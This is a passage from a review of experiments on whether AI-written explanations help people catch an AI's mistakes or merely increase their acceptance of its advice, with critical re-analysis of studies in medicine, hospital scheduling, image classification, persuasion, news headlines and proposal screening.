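Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, supply one. In their model, a medical student considers five diagnoses, one of which is right, and an AI with accuracy μ recommends one of the five. Let p be the probability that the student gives to that diagnosis before hearing the AI's advice, and r the probability that an ideal reasoner would give it afterwards. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong diagnoses, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives:

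r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × 4μ/(1 − μ)

Both sides are in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For an AI that is right 73% of the time, the last term is about 10.8, so a recommendation without an explanation should multiply the odds of the recommended diagnosis by about 10.8.

An explanation adds another factor. Let q, between 0 and 1, be how good the explanation seems, and let λ be how strongly the student responds to that impression. The new probability, r′, is then given by:

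r′/(1 − r′) = r/(1 − r) × exp(λq)

The factor exp(λq) is 1 if the student ignores the explanation and greater than 1 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the factor should equal the chance of seeing an explanation this good when the AI is right, divided by the chance of seeing one when the AI is wrong. Khanna and colleagues assume that explanations seem equally good in both cases on average, because a language model writes them to fit its own answer and has no separate access to the truth. If an explanation of a given quality is equally likely in both cases, the correct factor is 1, and any higher value is a mistake.

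This mistake helps when the AI is right, because the recommended diagnosis is the true one and the student moves towards it. When the AI is wrong, the true diagnosis is one of the other four, which share the remaining probability, 1 − r. As the recommended diagnosis gains, that remainder shrinks, and the true diagnosis shrinks in proportion:

probability of the truth with an explanation = probability without one × (1 − r′)/(1 − r)

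In a hypothetical example, a student initially assigns a 40% probability to the true diagnosis and 20% to one of the wrong ones. The AI is right 73% of the time, and its explanation doubles the odds the student gives to whichever diagnosis it recommends.

| Probability the student gives to the true diagnosis | AI recommends the true diagnosis | AI recommends the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 40% | 40% |
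| After the recommendation alone | 87.8% | 13.5% |
| After the recommendation and explanation | 93.5% | 7.8% |

The explanation adds 5.7 points when the AI is right and takes away 5.7 when it is wrong. Because the AI is usually right, the average gain is 2.6 points, even though the student learns nothing from the explanation. The model also implies that explanations matter most when r is near one half, where the student is torn, and hardly at all when r is close to 0 or 1.

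### The experiment with medical students

Khanna and colleagues tested these predictions on 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100% among five diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided it again, making 3,855 decisions in all. About half the students also saw a short written explanation. The cases came from a test bank of 817, on which the AI had been right 73.4% of the time. The students had scored 61.7% in an opening test without the AI.

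| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the true diagnosis, AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Probability given to the true diagnosis, AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Confidence, AI right | 0.890 | 0.922 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | 0.840 | 0.886 |
| Accuracy the students seemed to attribute to the AI, AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy the students seemed to attribute to the AI, AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

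Confidence here is the sum of the squared probabilities. It ranges from 0.2 for someone who rates all five diagnoses equally likely to 1 for someone who is certain. The last two rows apply Bayes' rule in reverse to find how accurate an ideal reasoner would have to think the AI was to change their mind as much as the students did.

Explanations raised the probability of the true diagnosis by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for a net gain of 3.3 points. The abstract of another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6. That version is undated but appears to be an earlier draft, since it has a heading marked "OLD" and a reference to a table without a number. The December 2025 figures are the better ones to use because the draft's own main table also has 6.3 and 4.9, and its abstract's figures would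 produce a net gain of about 1.9 points, not the 3.2 it reports.

The paper's abstract stresses that students treated the AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. Most of that excess was present without explanations, which added only 4.3 points when the AI was right and 3.4 when it was wrong. These increases are similar, so explanations seem to have made students more willing to accept advice in general, with little change in their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations made this ability worse, because students revised their beliefs more in response to wrong advice. But wrong advice usually contradicts what a competent student already thinks, so it leaves more room for revision than right advice that confirms it. The fall in the confidence gap between right and wrong advice, from 0.050 to 0.036, is better evidence for their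 claim.

The results are less secure because each student saw only 4 wrong recommendations, along with 11 right ones, and these were apparently the same for everybody. The loss of 4.9 points is therefore based on about a thousand decisions but only four mistakes by the AI, and an unusually convincing explanation for one of those mistakes could account for much of the loss.

The other is the choice of measure. Someone who thinks a diagnosis is 80% likely can raise their average probability on the truth by claiming to be certain, so this measure rewards overconfidence. The students' pay did not. They earned up to 2 yuan for each set of final probabilities under a quadratic rule, which pays most on average to people who report what they really believe. The study's registration, Khanna (2025), in *Belief Updating under AI Advice*, listed this score as a main outcome. With A for the probability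 given to the true diagnosis and S for confidence as defined above, the rule simplifies to:

payment = 1 + 2A − S

The published averages imply that students earned about 1.48 yuan without explanations and 1.51 with them. Under the model, giving more weight to an AI they already overrated should have reduced their pay. The rise is tiny and could be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that the explanations only persuaded students. Some students may have learned from them.

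### Who gained and who lost

The averages hide large differences between students who initially had the right diagnosis and those who did not. When the AI recommended a wrong diagnosis to students who had been right, they ended up giving the correct diagnosis a probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. When it recommended the right diagnosis to students who had been wrong, explanations raised that probability from 74.6% to 88.4%. Explanations made almost no difference when the student and the AI were both right from the start. The model predicts this pattern because the students who end up torn are those whose own view conflicts with the AI's.

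Even so, the recommendation did more harm than the explanation. According to *AI Transparency Paradox*, the students who were right when the AI was wrong had assigned 79.9% to the true diagnosis before hearing any advice. The recommendation alone lowered that figure by about 44 points, and adding the explanation lowered it by another 14.

Khanna's team also compared students by competence and confidence, and found that wrong advice most harmed those who were competent but unsure of themselves. Explanations cut the probability these students gave to the truth from 22.4% to 10.0% when the AI was wrong, and raised it only from 87.9% to 91.5% when the AI was right. For an AI that is right 73% of the time, that is a net loss of 0.72 points. (The paper's conclusion gives a gain of 1.0 for the same group, which does not follow from these figures.) Students who were less competent but confident gained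 9.9 points. This pattern is worrying because a competent person with doubts is the sort of overseer one would want. But the comparison was exploratory, and in the combined analysis the extra harm to competent students could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that developers should show explanations selectively, and estimate that showing them only to the less competent half of users would be worth 43% more than showing them to everyone. By their own figures, however, this would reduce the average gain from 3.3 points to about 2.4, because the less competent half gained 4.7 points from explanations and the other half would gain nothing. Their estimate is higher only because they applied the 4.7-point gain to every diagnosis. (Their dollar values are also a hundred times smaller than their formula gives.) Withholding explanations would raise the average only if it were limited to people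 who do worse with them on balance, such as the competent but unsure students, and a hospital would first have to identify those people.

### Adding probabilities

A common proposal for reducing overreliance is to show how uncertain the AI is. Khanna and colleagues showed half of the students a single recommended diagnosis and the other half probabilities, such as 70% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. They expected the probabilities to protect students from bad explanations.

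| Probability given to the true diagnosis when the AI was wrong | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities, compared with 3.1 among those who saw a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that the probabilities had raised. But students with both probabilities and explanations still did better on the AI's mistakes than students with a single recommendation and an explanation. The loss was larger with probabilities because scores without explanations were higher in that group. The 3.5-point difference between the losses has a standard error of about 3.2, so it may not be real.

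The probabilities may also have given students information that the model leaves out. The model treats the two formats as equally informative, on the assumption that a wrong AI gives no hint about which other diagnosis is right. But the registration describes the formats as one suggestion and two suggestions, and when an AI's first choice is wrong, its second will sometimes be right. An explanation could then do harm by drawing attention away from the second choice, without making the first more convincing.

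The experiment's results for a single recommendation, the simplest and most common format, are by themselves a problem for the persuasion view. They give no clear evidence that explanations made wrong advice more convincing. The loss of 3.1 points could be due to chance, and the accuracy that students seemed to attribute to the AI on its mistakes fell slightly when they saw an explanation, from 80.0% to 78.6%.

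### Attention without acceptance

If explanations reassure people, they should also change where people look. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested this with eye-tracking glasses at a German hospital. Sixteen people, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, reviewed suggested changes to a staff rota. Each person accepted or declined 12 suggestions, six with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

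When people were given explanations, the median share of time they spent looking at the rota fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent looking at the list of suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations replaced checking and reassured people, much as placebic explanations do. Most people who engaged with the explanations liked them, and several said the explanations made them more willing to follow the advice.

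But people didn't follow the suggestions more often when they came with explanations. They accepted an average of 4.44 of the six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and their confidence was 5.69 and 5.75 respectively on a seven-point scale. Explanations also make the list longer to read, so the share of time left for the rota would tend to fall even if people checked it just as carefully. The average time spent on the rota fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but it varied so much between people that the researchers found no reliable change. Because they did not classify the suggestions as right or wrong, the study can't show whether paying less attention to the rota led anyone to miss a mistake. The study supports the persuasion view's claim that people look less at the facts when they have a reason to read, but not its claim that they then agree more.

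The same people saw forecasts of staffing needs with and without a shaded band for uncertainty. Many misread the band by looking at its peak instead of its width, and average confidence was 3.94 with the band and 5.00 without it. If other professionals find uncertainty as hard to read, that may help explain why they are so glad to have an explanation in words alongside it.

### If fluency depended on correctness

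The model's results depend on the assumption that explanations of wrong advice seem as good as explanations of right advice. Khanna and colleagues did not measure this, and it isn't true of people. *AI Transparency Paradox* discusses an experiment by Graeber and colleagues in which people explained their answers to financial questions to others. The explanations helped correct answers spread more than wrong ones, largely because people who were right gave richer explanations.

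Suppose the same were true of an AI that is right 73% of the time, and that it explained 80% of its right recommendations fluently but only 40% of its wrong ones. The AI would then have an 84% chance of being right when its explanation was fluent and a 47% chance when it was clumsy. A user who accepted only fluently explained advice would catch 60% of the errors without checking anything or knowing anything about the subject. The user's d′ would be about 1.1, far higher than people managed in the used-car and exam-problem experiments.

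Better error detection does not prove that people are checking the explanations. Students given written reasons agreed with more right answers to law school questions and recovered from more wrong ones. They may have checked the arguments, or they may have noticed that the arguments for wrong answers read less well. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the errors and the quality of the writing separately. If two explanations are equally well written but one contains an error that readers could find, only people who check will treat them differently. If two explanations make the same points but one is badly written, only people who go by fluency will treat them differently.

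*Fool Me Once?* (2024) comes close to such a test. In it, 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with an AI that explained its recommendations in words, in pictures, in both or not at all. The recommendations and the explanations could each be right or wrong. When a right recommendation came with an explanation full of errors, participants did worse. They evidently noticed the errors and held them against the recommendation. The model can't account for this, because exp(λq) is never less than 1. It would need to measure quality relative to what readers expect, so that a poor explanation could count against an answer.

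When the AI's recommendation was wrong but its explanation was correct, people were more likely to agree with the mistake. This is a bigger problem for the checking view than a convincing but false explanation would be, because a doctor may check the X-ray, confirm that everything in the explanation is true, and still be misled. True statements about an image need not support the diagnosis. Explanations in words raised the most concern about overreliance.

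Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found a similar habit among people using an AI that classified images. People underestimated the AI's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen it at work. The apparent quality of explanations can therefore make people trust an AI too little as well as too much.

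Other experiments show limits to persuasion. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision Song Contest songs had won or lost. Some were given "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. People tended to go with their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy but correct ones did not significantly improve it. If explanations simply added weight to whatever the AI recommended, correct ones should normally have improved accuracy too.

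These results are consistent with the view that people treat the quality of an explanation as evidence about the answer, but not with the idea, which many readers took from the photocopier study, that any reason will do. Judging answers this way harms people only to the extent that the quality of the explanation is unrelated to the quality of the answer. A developer can therefore make users worse off by improving the writing. If an AI's clumsy explanations tend to accompany its mistakes, polishing them removes a warning sign that users were right to rely on.

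## The view that design and purpose decide the effect

On the third view, design decisions about what an explanation includes, how it looks and how to tell whether it works determine whether it helps people check an AI or persuades them to agree. In the maze experiments, for example, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the AI's route highlighted than when they read it as directions. If format alone can change the result, there may be no general answer to whether explanations reduce overreliance.

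Supporters of this view can easily explain conflicting results, but if the view fits every possible result, it can't be used to predict any of them. They therefore have to say which decisions matter, and they point mainly to what the designers wanted, who reads the explanation, and how the team judged success.

### Pitfalls and dark patterns

In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) introduced the title term for harm that explanations cause without anyone intending to mislead users. Users may trust a system too much, for example, or overestimate what it can do. A *dark pattern of explainability* is an explanation or interface that someone deliberately builds to mislead users or serve another party's interests. The same explanation could be either, depending on its designers' intent, and a pitfall becomes a dark pattern if someone notices and exploits it. Ehsan and Riedl don't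 think good intentions excuse designers. They want designers to look for pitfalls in advance, because pitfalls often come to light only after people have used an explanation.

The line between dark patterns and pitfalls is less clear than these definitions suggest. Ehsan and Riedl say the intent behind a dark pattern can come from putting growth and adoption ahead of responsible stewardship, but they also list pressure for adoption "at all costs" among the causes of pitfalls. A misleading explanation that a company keeps because it helps sales could belong in either category.

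Their main example comes from *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), in which 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no background in AI watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots moved identically and differed only in how they explained themselves. One gave reasons in everyday language, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how useful each possible action would be. Viewers were not told what the numbers meant, and the numbers did not show why one action was better than another.

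Many viewers were impressed by the numbers anyway. Students associated them with logical thinking, and some who couldn't yet make sense of them expected to be able to use them later. People without an AI background took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's intelligence. The researchers had included the numbers in good faith, as a baseline, and had not expected this reaction.

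Ehsan and Riedl call this unwarranted trust, but the rankings support them only in part. Students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, but had no more confidence in its ability to do the task, and people without an AI background had less. Students had the most confidence in the robot that gave reasons, although it was no better at the task than the others. Its reasons were what a person might plausibly have said while making the same moves, and they played no part in choosing the moves. If confidence without better performance is a pitfall, the everyday language was a bigger pitfall than the numbers. The viewers had no decisions to make, so the study can't show whether the explanations would lead people to accept bad advice.

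In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) started from five known types of deceptive interface and worked out how each could apply to explanations.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Nagging | Clicking "Why was this recommended to me?" opens the explanation but also the advertiser's page |
| Obstruction | An explanation lists "factors such as..." and leaves out sensitive ones, such as family status |
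| Sneaking | A map app explains a route by naming shops along the way |
| Interface interference | A countdown to the end of a guaranteed price starts when a customer opens the explanation |
| Forced action | An online shop explains a recommendation only after the customer has placed an order |

The researchers thought of these possibilities themselves and did not survey real products. Most of them would make explanations annoying, hard to reach or useful for advertising, but would not make a wrong recommendation more convincing. An experiment that measured only acceptance could miss them. The incomplete list of factors is the most relevant to error detection, because a user can't object to a factor that the company has left out. Chromik and colleagues also fear that a legal duty to explain could produce something like today's cookie notices, which satisfy the law without helping users. Where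 the law requires explanations, people who can't find one may conclude that no algorithm was involved.

### Choosing the explanations that people like

Designers can produce a persuasive explanation without meaning to persuade anyone, simply by testing several versions and keeping the one that users trust most. Suppose a team tests ten versions, and users' trust in a version is unrelated to how many errors it helps them catch. If both follow a bell curve, the most trusted version will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for trust, but at the mean for error detection. If the correlation between the two were 0.2, choosing by trust would improve error detection by about 0.3 standard deviations, and if it were −0.2, choosing by trust would reduce error detection by the same amount.

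Researchers have long recommended measures of this kind. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) suggested that the most powerful and direct test of a system with explanations might be how easy it is to get people to adopt it. It also warned that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed how choosing explanations by trust can go wrong. People judged from photographs of 24 meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. For half of the meals, 65 participants saw four similar meals as an explanation, and for the other half they saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

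| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Willingness to accept, c | −0.22 | −0.46 |

The last two rows follow from the average rates above them. People preferred and trusted the list of ingredients, but caught fewer errors with it. The designers would not have noticed this from overall accuracy either, because it did not differ significantly between the two versions. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each version, but the team repeated the experiment and got the same main results. They compared error detection only between the two versions, so it is unclear whether either helped people catch more errors than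 the AI's answer alone.

People's preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of making their own judgements, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredients took more thought. They think people predicting the AI's answers disliked this effort but could not avoid it, while people making their own decisions could skip it and trust the AI. A company that tested its explanations on the prediction task would have chosen the better version, but only because people preferred it.

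Satisfaction, like trust, doesn't reliably show whether an explanation helps. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) studied an assistant that taught people chess and concluded that most explanations increase satisfaction whether or not they are good or even correct. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people learned how to get the most from Social Security, the American state pension system. Explanations they could act on improved their test results, but placebic (uninformative) explanations also satisfied them, and satisfaction was only weakly related to test performance.

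Researchers still base design advice on users' impressions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained the decisions of various AI models, with and without a written interpretation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers recommend adding such text to charts, but acknowledge that it may have created only an illusion of understanding. They did not measure error detection. They advise developers of high-stakes systems to test it, but a product team could easily add the text without doing so.

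Anik and Bunt (2026) discuss a similar result from their own work in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They gave 32 people either short or detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. The detailed explanations took more effort to read, but people preferred them, trusted the system more and felt they understood it better. These ratings would usually count as a clear success, but Anik and Bunt point out that people who overestimate their understanding could give the same ratings. They did not find clear evidence of harm.

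### Making explanations more persuasive on purpose

If the intention to persuade causes the harm, explanations designed to be more persuasive should cause more harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people. Half judged whether students would pass a course, and half judged whether adults earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw predictions by the language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time.

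Within each half, one group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw explanations, which were neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. The extreme explanations imitated propaganda and used logical fallacies. One described any doubt that a student would pass as "a baseless attack" on the student's potential. Each of the eight groups had 40 people. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

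The team had registered three predictions before the experiment, and the results supported none of them.

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as persuasion increases | No significant difference between conditions (p = 0.44) |
| People follow the AI more as persuasion increases | They followed it most with neutral explanations, and the increase tapered off with extreme ones |
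| Confidence becomes a worse guide to accuracy as persuasion increases | No sign of a substantial effect |

The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but the only clearly significant difference was between neutral explanations and no explanation. The decline from neutral to extreme explanations may therefore be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that persuasive language did not add to the effect of a neutral explanation.

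The other results are exploratory because the team had not registered them as hypotheses. Explanations increased acceptance of the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of its right ones. People took longer to answer after reading extreme explanations. About 30% of participants who saw a neutral explanation or none outperformed the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive or extreme ones, but this difference was not significant.

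Simple arithmetic connects the first of these exploratory results to the registered ones. When there are only two possible answers, each extra acceptance of a right prediction adds a correct judgement, and each extra acceptance of a wrong one removes one. If people follow the AI more often and their accuracy stays the same, half of the extra acceptances must therefore be mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and explanations lead people to accept six more predictions, three right and three wrong. Acceptance then rises by 4.3 percentage points for right predictions and by 10 points for wrong ones, so people become worse at discriminating between the two.

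But accuracy may have changed slightly. If acceptance had risen by six points for both right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have improved by 2.4 points, which is hard to detect with 80 people in each condition. The experiment is good evidence that explanations increased acceptance, but weaker evidence that they made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Marusich and colleagues suggest that people did not find the extreme explanations convincing. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports a similar result for texts that used urgency, authority or social proof (the suggestion that other people already agree). Average trust was 3.90 with these cues and 3.97 without them, perhaps because the well-educated participants recognised them as sales language. Neither study tested these interpretations directly, but both results are consistent with readers treating obvious persuasion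 as a warning sign.

The neutral explanations were also neutral only in tone. All three types of explanation gave reasons to accept the AI's prediction, and the neutral type did so without any exaggeration that would make readers wary. One neutral explanation, supporting the prediction that a married executive earned more than $108,000, mentioned that she worked only 28 hours a week but immediately added that executives often receive bonuses and stock options.

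### Explanations of false claims

Experiments with deliberately misleading explanations test more directly whether purpose matters. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only the labels, and others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Everyone received both honest feedback, with correct labels, and deceptive feedback, with wrong labels.

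| Effect of deceptive feedback on belief, on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made wrong labels more convincing, as the persuasion view predicts, although the labels themselves caused most of the harm. But people also paid some attention to the reasoning. They rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the explanation did not logically support the claim that the headline was true than when it did. For true headlines, flawed logic made no clear difference. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines slightly more among people who thought they knew a lot about the topic.

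The paper's title refers to another comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and deception itself may not explain the difference. A deceptive label, like the wrong advice to medical students, often contradicts what people already believe, so they have more room to change their minds. The researchers had also selected the explanations for relevance, so a typical explanation from GPT-3 might have been less convincing, though newer models write far better.

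The readers could not see anyone's intentions. An explanation in this experiment was deceptive because it supported a wrong label, and an honest system produces the same kind of text whenever it explains one of its own mistakes. Danry and colleagues note that misleading explanations can also arise from a model's errors, or from training on human feedback, which may reward answers that match what users already believe. A dishonest operator, unlike an honest one, can choose which false claims to defend and how often. That difference affects the system's total harm, but it doesn't help a reader who is looking at a single wrong answer.

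### What good intentions can fix

Ehsan and Riedl recommend that researchers study how different groups interpret explanations. They want designers to encourage people to reflect instead of simply accepting what they read, for example by asking what-if questions or showing a system's imperfections. They also recommend that organisations train designers and users to recognise pitfalls, involve users in design, and ask managers to imagine the worst possible headline about their product. Anik and Bunt would add warning labels, statements of what an explanation is not meant to do, and regular audits. Ehsan and Riedl call their proposals a first step, and neither paper tests whether its remedies help people catch more errors.

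The nurse-scheduling experiment suggests that involving users is not enough. Rollwagen and colleagues developed their system with experts, and people's trust in it correlated strongly with how explainable they found it (r = 0.71). But its explanations drew attention away from the rota without changing acceptance. The researchers concluded that the explanations were not noticeable and concise enough to influence decisions reliably. This treats the lack of influence as the problem, but more influential explanations might also have led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

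Another option is to test the explanations themselves. Knight, Kennedy and Carvalho (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, examine AI feedback for language learners that looks helpful but is fundamentally flawed. A learner who needs the feedback is unlikely to notice that it is wrong, and may rate it highly. The paper's benchmark assesses feedback on six qualities, including whether it correctly identifies the learner's mistake and explains the cause. This kind of testing can keep bad explanations from reaching users, but it can't show what users will do with the explanations that pass.

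Good intentions therefore do little if they only affect the tone of an explanation. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, acceptance still increased without the propaganda. It might help more to change the content, for instance by including reasons against the recommendation, or to change how a team chooses between versions. The designers of the meal experiment could have picked the better explanation with the same motives if they had looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong. But a company that profits from acceptance could use the same figures to pick the list of ingredients.

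## Whether language-model explanations improve judgement or only raise acceptance

Explanations should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers if they help with checking, and more if they only persuade. Results for explanations written by language models have so far been mixed. Students who read a model's reasons for its answers to law school questions corrected more of its mistakes, while medical students who read its reasons for diagnoses moved further towards its wrong diagnoses.

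### Confidence, length and sources

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence after reading them. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy, as Palod and colleagues note in their summary. Longer explanations also made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

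Longer explanations raise people's confidence in an answer, which is good evidence that explanations persuade. People can judge length, like fluency, without knowing the subject, and a language model can write as much about a wrong answer as about a right one. But higher confidence doesn't always change a decision. Someone who goes from 70% to 80% sure of an answer would have accepted it anyway, and if confidence rises equally for right and wrong answers, the person is no worse at telling them apart.

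Steyvers and colleagues also reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The default explanations had apparently left out useful information about the model's confidence that they could have included.

Some of people's confidence after reading an explanation comes from the advice itself. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined, whether they had asked for its advice or it had appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often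 as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Researchers who compared explained advice only with no advice would wrongly attribute much of these effects to the explanation.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that varied whether a model's answers to general knowledge questions came with an explanation, with sources, or with an explanation that contradicted itself. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which fits the view that they raise acceptance without improving judgement. But people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

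Listing sources makes an answer look better supported, but it did not increase reliance on wrong answers. This is evidence against the view that people accept whatever looks well supported. The simplest explanation is that some people used the sources to check the answers. The result for inconsistencies suggests that people read the explanations closely enough to notice a contradiction. This protects them only if the model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong, and only if they don't reject a similar number of right answers for the same reason.

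When explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, people may become better or worse at telling the two apart. Suppose people accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of discrimination) of 0.52. If explanations raise these rates to 80% and 60%, d′ rises slightly, to 0.59. If they raise the rates to 75% and 60%, it falls to 0.42. Reliance on right and wrong answers increases in both cases, so knowing that it increased isn't enough to tell whether people's judgement got worse.

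### Reasons to reject an idea

Most of these experiments use quiz questions or invented cases. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, studied a real competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs. Seventy-two experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 proposals for improving health equity should advance to the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons.

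Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Reasons made no difference when the AI recommended a pass, or when it recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts.

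This roughly fits the checking view. The written reasons added nothing to the recommendation's influence when screeners could look up a fact, but screeners deferred to the argument when they had nothing else to go on. Mouse-click records also fit this view. Screeners who engaged more with recommendations to fail a proposal on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when the recommendations came with written reasons. But screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted a recommendation, and an override isn't necessarily correct.

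A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports on the quality of 3,002 decisions. Screeners made better decisions with AI than without it. Adding reasons to the AI's recommendations made screeners comply more but did not improve their decisions further. They complied most when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria.

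The 2026 version is less favourable to explanations than the 2025 version, which found only that the reasons failed to help. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved decisions, but adding reasons cancelled out the benefit. Screeners who saw reasons were particularly likely to follow recommendations to reject. Some of those recommendations were wrong, so the screeners turned down substantially more ideas that an expert panel thought should advance. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for cases in which a person rightly overrules the AI.

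Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's account of the 2026 version, reports that screeners agreed with about 75% of the AI's recommendations both with and without reasons. Screeners without AI, who had not seen the recommendations, reached the same verdicts in 54% of cases. So most of the AI's influence came from the recommendation. If agreement was really about equal with and without reasons, the reasons must have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. The reasons also reduced the number of weak proposals that screeners let through, as one would expect if people became readier to reject good and bad proposals alike.

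If most of the extra rejections had been right by the panel's standard, decisions would have improved, other things being equal. They did not, so about half or more of those rejections were probably wrong. Yet the AI's recommendations were good enough overall to improve decisions when screeners saw them without reasons. The written reasons therefore seem to have increased the AI's influence where it was least reliable, which would make screeners worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, as well as more likely to accept them. Confirming this would require the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, which neither account of the 2026 version gives.

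The standard of correctness is also less certain than in a quiz. According to Okoone, four experts supplied the benchmark, so a "wrong" rejection is one that they disagreed with, and nobody yet knows whether the rejected idea would have worked. The 3,002 decisions concern only 48 proposals. Each proposal received about 63 decisions, or 21 in each condition if the team divided them evenly, so a few good proposals with unusually convincing arguments against them could account for much of the harm. The study also had fewer participants than the team had planned, which was around 400 according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

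Even so, this is the most realistic evidence that written reasons can do harm. The type of harm matters because a weak proposal that gets through faces another round of judging, while a good one that a screener rejects may never get a second look, leaving the organisation little chance of discovering the mistake.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues tested how explanations affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They showed people who had finished high school problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a basic payment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw the answer alone, and the other four each saw it with a different explanation: the full reasoning text, a summary of the reasoning by GPT-4o-mini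 (similar to what commercial chatbots display), an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

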